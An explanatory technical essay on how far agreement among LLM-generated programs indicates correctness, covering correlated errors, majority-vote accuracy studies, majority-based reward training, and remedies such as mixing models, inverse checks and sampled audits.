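Disagreement among programs doesn't prove that any of them is wrong if the task has several correct outputs. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, give the example of replacing the question marks in "??" with letters so that the result contains an "a", where both "aa" and "ab" are correct. In a vote, the correct programs may split between several outputs and lose to a wrong output that more programs share. Dai and colleagues suspect that most requests for code allow more than one correct result.

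### Five programs that agree

Suppose a model's programs fail with probability 0.9 on 5% of inputs and 0.02 on the rest, and that wrong outputs for the same input always match. A single program then fails on 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4% of inputs. The next table shows how often five programs all agree.

| | On the hard 5% | On the other 95% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five right | 0.05 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0 | 0.95 × 0.98⁵ = 0.859 | 0.859 |
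| All five wrong | 0.05 × 0.9⁵ = 0.030 | 0.95 × 0.02⁵ ≈ 0 | 0.030 |

The five programs agree on about 89% of inputs, and about 3.3% of their unanimous outputs are wrong. If each program failed on 6.4% of inputs independently of the others, only about 1.5 unanimous outputs in a million would be wrong. A team that assumed independence would underestimate this error rate by a factor of more than 20,000.

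Adding more programs to a majority vote hardly helps because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, voting can't correct the output on inputs that most programs get wrong. The majority output is still wrong on about 5% of inputs, compared with 6.4% for one program.

Disagreements would not reveal the problem either. Two of these programs disagree on 4.6% of inputs, which shows only that their average error rate is at least 2.3%. About four fifths of the disagreements fall on the easier inputs, where the majority is nearly always right.

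Requiring more programs to agree is more effective here than adding programs to a majority vote. If the team accepts an output only when twenty programs agree, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls to about 1%, though the programs agree on only 64% of inputs. This works because the programs are less consistent on the hard inputs than on the easy ones. If they failed on the hard inputs with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the share of unanimous outputs that are wrong would rise from about 5.2% with five programs to 6.1% with twenty.

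The result also depends on how often wrong outputs match. If the failing programs split evenly between two wrong outputs on each hard input, only about 0.2% of the outputs on which five programs agree are wrong. But choosing the most common output would still fail on the hard inputs if enough programs voted, because each program has a 45% chance of producing each wrong output and only a 10% chance of producing the correct one.

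### How accurate the majority is in practice

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked majority outputs against known answers for 500 contest tasks, keeping 20 test inputs for each. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote the programs. The table shows the percentage of test inputs on which the majority output was correct, overall and for three of the contest websites that supplied the tasks.

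| Programs voting | All tasks | AtCoder | Codeforces | CodeChef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39 | 94.75 | 94.44 | 92.80 |
| 8 | 94.73 | 95.00 | 94.81 | 92.80 |
| 16 | 95.13 | 96.61 | 95.06 | 92.80 |

Using sixteen programs instead of four removed only about 13% of the wrong outputs, and none on the CodeChef tasks. If most wrong majorities came from unlucky samples, sixteen programs should have done much better than four, unless many votes were very close. More likely, most of the programs DeepSeek-R1 writes are wrong on the inputs where the vote is still wrong.

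Wu and colleagues also used the voted outputs to choose the best program for each task. With eight candidates, 85% of the chosen programs passed all 20 tests with the known answers.

More agreement among programs did not mean more accurate tests in a comparison of two ways to produce test inputs. A model either wrote the inputs directly or wrote a generator to produce them. The programs agreed more often on the directly written inputs, at 82.0% compared with 78.8% on the generated ones. But known correct solutions passed only 77.4% of the tests from directly written inputs, compared with 87.9% of the tests from generated inputs.

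Voting can still be much better than trusting one program. Launer and colleagues sampled 64 programs per task from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and ran them on the test inputs of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. They gave each program a point for every input on which its output matched another program's, then chose the program with the most points. This method solved 41.2% of tasks, compared with 30.8% for picking a program at random.

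On 48.9% of the tasks, at least one of the 64 programs was correct. On about 8% of tasks, therefore, the model had written a correct program but the vote chose a wrong one. On the remaining 51.1%, all 64 programs were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded.

Dai and colleagues describe a problem on which voting fails in this way. The task is to replace the question marks in one string with letters so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a correct program only 7% of the time. Its most common mistake, made 23% of the time, was failing to move on to the next letter of the second string. Sampling more programs makes this mistake more likely to win the vote.

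Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, had ten models propose repairs for 525 bugs in Java projects and compared ways of choosing ten candidates for each bug. When they chose the candidates whose text was most similar to the others, at least one candidate passed the tests for only 22 to 25 bugs. Taking the first candidate from each model produced a passing repair for 97 bugs, and choosing dissimilar candidates did so for up to 164.

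They call this a popularity trap. It is weaker evidence against voting on outputs, because correct programs can look very different and still give the same output. Ten near-copies are also a poor choice when tests can pick out the right one, since they tend to succeed or fail together.

### How many errors disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues tested whether disagreement among programs signals errors, using 16 models and two benchmarks of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. Among tasks where comparison with the reference solution revealed an error, the programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks. On the remaining tasks, about a third, the researchers found no disagreement despite the errors.

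The average error rate over all tasks was 30% on MBPP and 11% on HumanEval. On tasks with no observed disagreement, it was 19% and 5%. Agreement therefore reduced the expected error by less than half on MBPP and by slightly more than half on HumanEval.

Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmarks. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a task description may be ambiguous or a reference solution incorrect. If all ten programs follow one reasonable reading of the description and the reference solution follows another, the experiment counts them all as wrong. Agreement can't reveal such a misunderstanding, because it doesn't show which reading the user intended.

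For GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of programs. The table gives the percentage of tasks with errors on which they saw a disagreement.

| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 33 |
| 5 | 64 | 58 |
| 10 | 72 | 70 |
| 25 | 77 | 83 |
| 50 | 81 | 82 |

Adding a second program reveals more than a third of the faulty tasks on MBPP. Each further program reveals fewer new ones, while the computation needed grows in proportion to the number of programs.

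Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the percentage from 54 to 81 on MBPP and from 56 to 76 on HumanEval. The increase is not necessarily an improvement, because a higher temperature can have two effects. It can expose existing mistakes by producing correct programs that disagree with the faulty ones, but it can also add new mistakes that are easy to notice because few programs share them.

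Ranking the 16 models by how rarely their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that the disagreement ranking can replace the correctness ranking, so benchmark designers would not have to write reference solutions. The result supports this for the models they tested, but a model that learned to repeat its mistakes more consistently would rise in the disagreement ranking without writing better programs.

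### Shared wrong answers across models

The largest studies of shared errors test models on questions, most of them multiple-choice, rather than on programming tasks. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question match more easily than two long wrong outputs, so the studies' percentages don't apply directly to code. But the studies do show whether models from different companies make different mistakes.

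*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

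Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the overlap among accurate models, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error. If the pattern also holds for code, better models will produce fewer wrong majorities, but agreement between them will be less useful for finding the errors that remain.

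A model's agreement with itself can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which OpenAI models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The two models' majority answers were about equally accurate, at 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. Ranking the two by consistency would therefore have put the slightly less accurate model first.

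### Rewarding a model for matching its own majority

Some developers train a model on its own majority answers. For each question, the model produces several answers, and the training program finds the most common one. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely, whether the majority was right or wrong.

When the most common output is wrong, the number of incorrect rewards depends on how the other outputs are spread. Suppose two of ten programs are correct, and each program gets 1 if it gives the most common output and 0 otherwise. If three programs share a wrong output and the other five are all wrong in different ways, those five correctly get 0, but the three get 1 and the two correct programs get 0, so five rewards are wrong. If all eight faulty programs share the same wrong output, all ten rewards are wrong.

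Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for a wrong majority. The model's most likely answer may itself be wrong, or the sample may happen to have a different majority from the one the model would give in the long run. For questions with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability that the model answers correctly. With *m* answers, the probability that the sample has the wrong majority by chance in this second sense is at most

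exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ = 0.7, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most about 8% for 32 answers and 0.6% for 64. If ρ = 0.3, the same limits apply to the chance that the majority is right, so doubling the sample makes the model more certain to receive a reward for the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues compared several training methods on mathematics and science questions, including the standard majority-vote reward. The models trained on the same questions that later measured their accuracy, but without the correct answers. The standard reward raised accuracy in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in four, and made training collapse in three. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers before and after training.

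| Model | AMC (competition mathematics) | AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (mathematics questions with answer options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 → 33.6 | 0.8 → collapse | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3 → 44.8 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 → 52.7 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.5 → 29.9 | 0.3 → collapse | 43.5 → collapse |

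Two of the three collapses happened where the model had answered fewer than 1% of questions correctly, so it had few correct majorities to learn from. But average starting accuracy does not reliably predict collapse. The Llama model improved on AMC, where it started at 18.5%, but collapsed on MMLU-Pro, where it started at 43.5%.

Wang and colleagues describe one collapsed training run, with Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025, in which the majority answers were nearly all wrong throughout. The share of answers that matched the majority rose almost to 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. Someone who could see only the level of agreement would have thought that training was going well.

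Launer and colleagues tried the same kind of reward on code. After training on half of the LiveCodeBench tasks, their model wrote correct programs for 34.5% of the other half, up from 31.6%. This gain is slightly smaller than the standard error of either figure. When they trained on the whole benchmark in four different ways, the accuracy of a single program rose from 30.8% to between 34.4% and 36.9%.

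But after this training, the share of tasks with at least one correct program among 64 fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. Voting among the model's programs also became slightly less accurate. These drops are small compared with the uncertainty, though all four variants showed them. Launer and colleagues attribute the drops to the programs' substantial agreement on wrong solutions, which led training to reward mistakes. Training seems to have given a single program part of the advantage of a vote, without teaching the model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

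The best argument for majority rewards is that the majority is often right, so most rewards push the model in the right direction. Training can tolerate some wrong majority answers, but a safety-critical system can't. Wu and colleagues used voted outputs from stronger models as tests in training, and their 14-billion-parameter model improved from 64.2% to 67.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench and from 59.1% to 63.4% on another. These scores come from the benchmark's own tests, so the gain wasn't just better agreement with the vote.

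They add that a wrong test may do little damage if it lowers the score of every program for a task by the same amount, because their training method compares those programs only with one another. This doesn't help if some programs share the majority's mistake, because those programs pass the wrong test and the correct ones fail it.

One precaution is to ignore weak majorities. GRPO, a common training method, reinforces each answer according to how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. If a fraction *f* of the answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, this number is √((1 − *f*)/*f*) for each rewarded answer. A rewarded answer therefore counts four times as much when 20% of answers match as when 80% do, although the smaller share is less trustworthy. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the most common answer only if it is well ahead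 of the others.

Wang and colleagues instead make smaller changes to the model when the vote is close. Their method did at least as well as the best of three alternatives in 24 of the 30 combinations. Both precautions reduce the harm from unlucky samples and scattered answers, but they would still accept a wrong output that nine out of ten programs share. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that identifying a wrong majority generally requires outside information.

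### Reducing the shared part of the error

Using different models helps to the extent that different inputs are hard for each. In the example with five programs, suppose three come from one model and two from another. For each model, 5% of inputs are hard, and half of these are hard for both. The share of unanimous outputs that are wrong falls from 3.3% to about 1.7%. If the same 5% were hard for both models, the share would stay at 3.3%.

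Wu and colleagues measured a similar but smaller effect. Majority outputs from four DeepSeek-R1 programs were correct 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two programs from DeepSeek-R1 and two from Qwen3-235B. Mixing the models removed about a quarter of the errors. Using four programs from each model raised accuracy only to 92.9%. The comparison didn't include four Qwen programs alone, so part of the gain could come from Qwen being the better model. Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the model helped more than changing the language or the prompt.

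Choosing models from different companies may not make them different enough. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose. They measured how much space a file-compression program could save by compressing two models' answers to open-ended prompts together, which reflects patterns the answers share. They then counted matching wrong answers on ten other benchmarks and corrected for matches expected by chance, including those expected because most models tend to choose certain wrong answers.

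Among the 38 models, even the most dissimilar pairs by this measure shared more errors than expected by chance, but the excess was about half as large as for the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect. The benchmarks consisted of questions, so nobody knows yet whether the measure would help choose models for writing code.

A slow exhaustive program can differ from the others in a more useful way. Many programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them. A slow program could try many possible centres and check whether all three points lie within the given radius of one of them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) and a radius of 6, it would find that the centre (5, 0) works and so disagree with the faulty programs. It follows the wording of the specification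 directly, without using the formula that the others got wrong.

Such a program is practical only for small inputs, or where a coarse search is good enough. It can't confirm that a fast program handles the largest inputs, where many contest programs run out of time or memory. It also doesn't help if both programs are based on the same misreading of the task.

For tasks with several correct outputs, Dai and colleagues ask the model for an exhaustive program, which lists every valid output, and then check whether another program's output is on the list. This check will accept wrong outputs if the list includes them, so they also compare the list with a third program that works backwards from an output to the inputs that could have produced it.

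Checking a property of the output is often easier than checking the output itself, but it reduces shared errors only if it rules out the particular wrong output that the programs have in common. The self-check mentioned earlier, that the radius must be at least half the greatest distance between two points, would miss the circle mistake, because that minimum is 5 here and the faulty programs calculate 13. A second check would catch the mistake, because the radius also can't exceed the greatest distance divided by √3, which is about 5.8 here.

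Models often write checks that are too weak. For the problem of filling in letters, 73% of the checks GPT-4o wrote accepted both the correct program and the most common wrong one. A check can also contain the same mistake as the program it tests. Another task required choosing at least as many black balls as white ones. One program always chose equal numbers, and a separately generated check made the same incorrect calculation and accepted the result.

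Working backwards is more promising because it usually requires a different algorithm. One program might convert numbers to Roman numerals, for example, and another might convert them back. If a number changes after passing through both, at least one program is wrong. But the number can come back unchanged even when both programs are wrong, if they follow the same wrong rule, such as writing 4 as IIII.

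Dai and colleagues used three models to test checks based on inverse problems. A program that passed was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best of the other checks. Translating the task into Chinese and comparing the resulting programs added little, presumably because the model still solved the same problem in the same way.

The complete tool gives no answer if no check succeeds. On LiveCodeBench, the programs it chose were correct about 7 percentage points more often than those chosen by a vote that required at least half of the programs to behave identically. It also found correct programs for some problems where no group of matching programs was that large. On 31 tasks with several correct outputs, its advantage over this vote was about 10 percentage points, but with so few tasks the difference could have been due to chance.

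None of these remedies shows how many of the outputs the programs agree on are still wrong. A team can estimate this by checking a random sample of those outputs against a trusted solution or by hand. If 10 of 300 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 6%. If none of the 300 are wrong, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This calculation doesn't assume that the programs fail independently.

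The person or program that checks the sample must not share the programs' mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. They recommend comparing a judge's results with known correct answers. A team also has to repeat the measurement when the model or the kind of task changes, and after training on majority answers, because such training can increase agreement without increasing accuracy.

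Wu and colleagues carried out such an audit on 150 tasks invented by a model and found that the voted test outputs were correct for 87.3% of them. With only 150 tasks, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. About 94% of the wrong outputs were empty because the task asked for a function without saying how the program should read its input and print its result. Knowing this, they could add a simple filter to remove such tests. An audit of this size is far too small to establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need.
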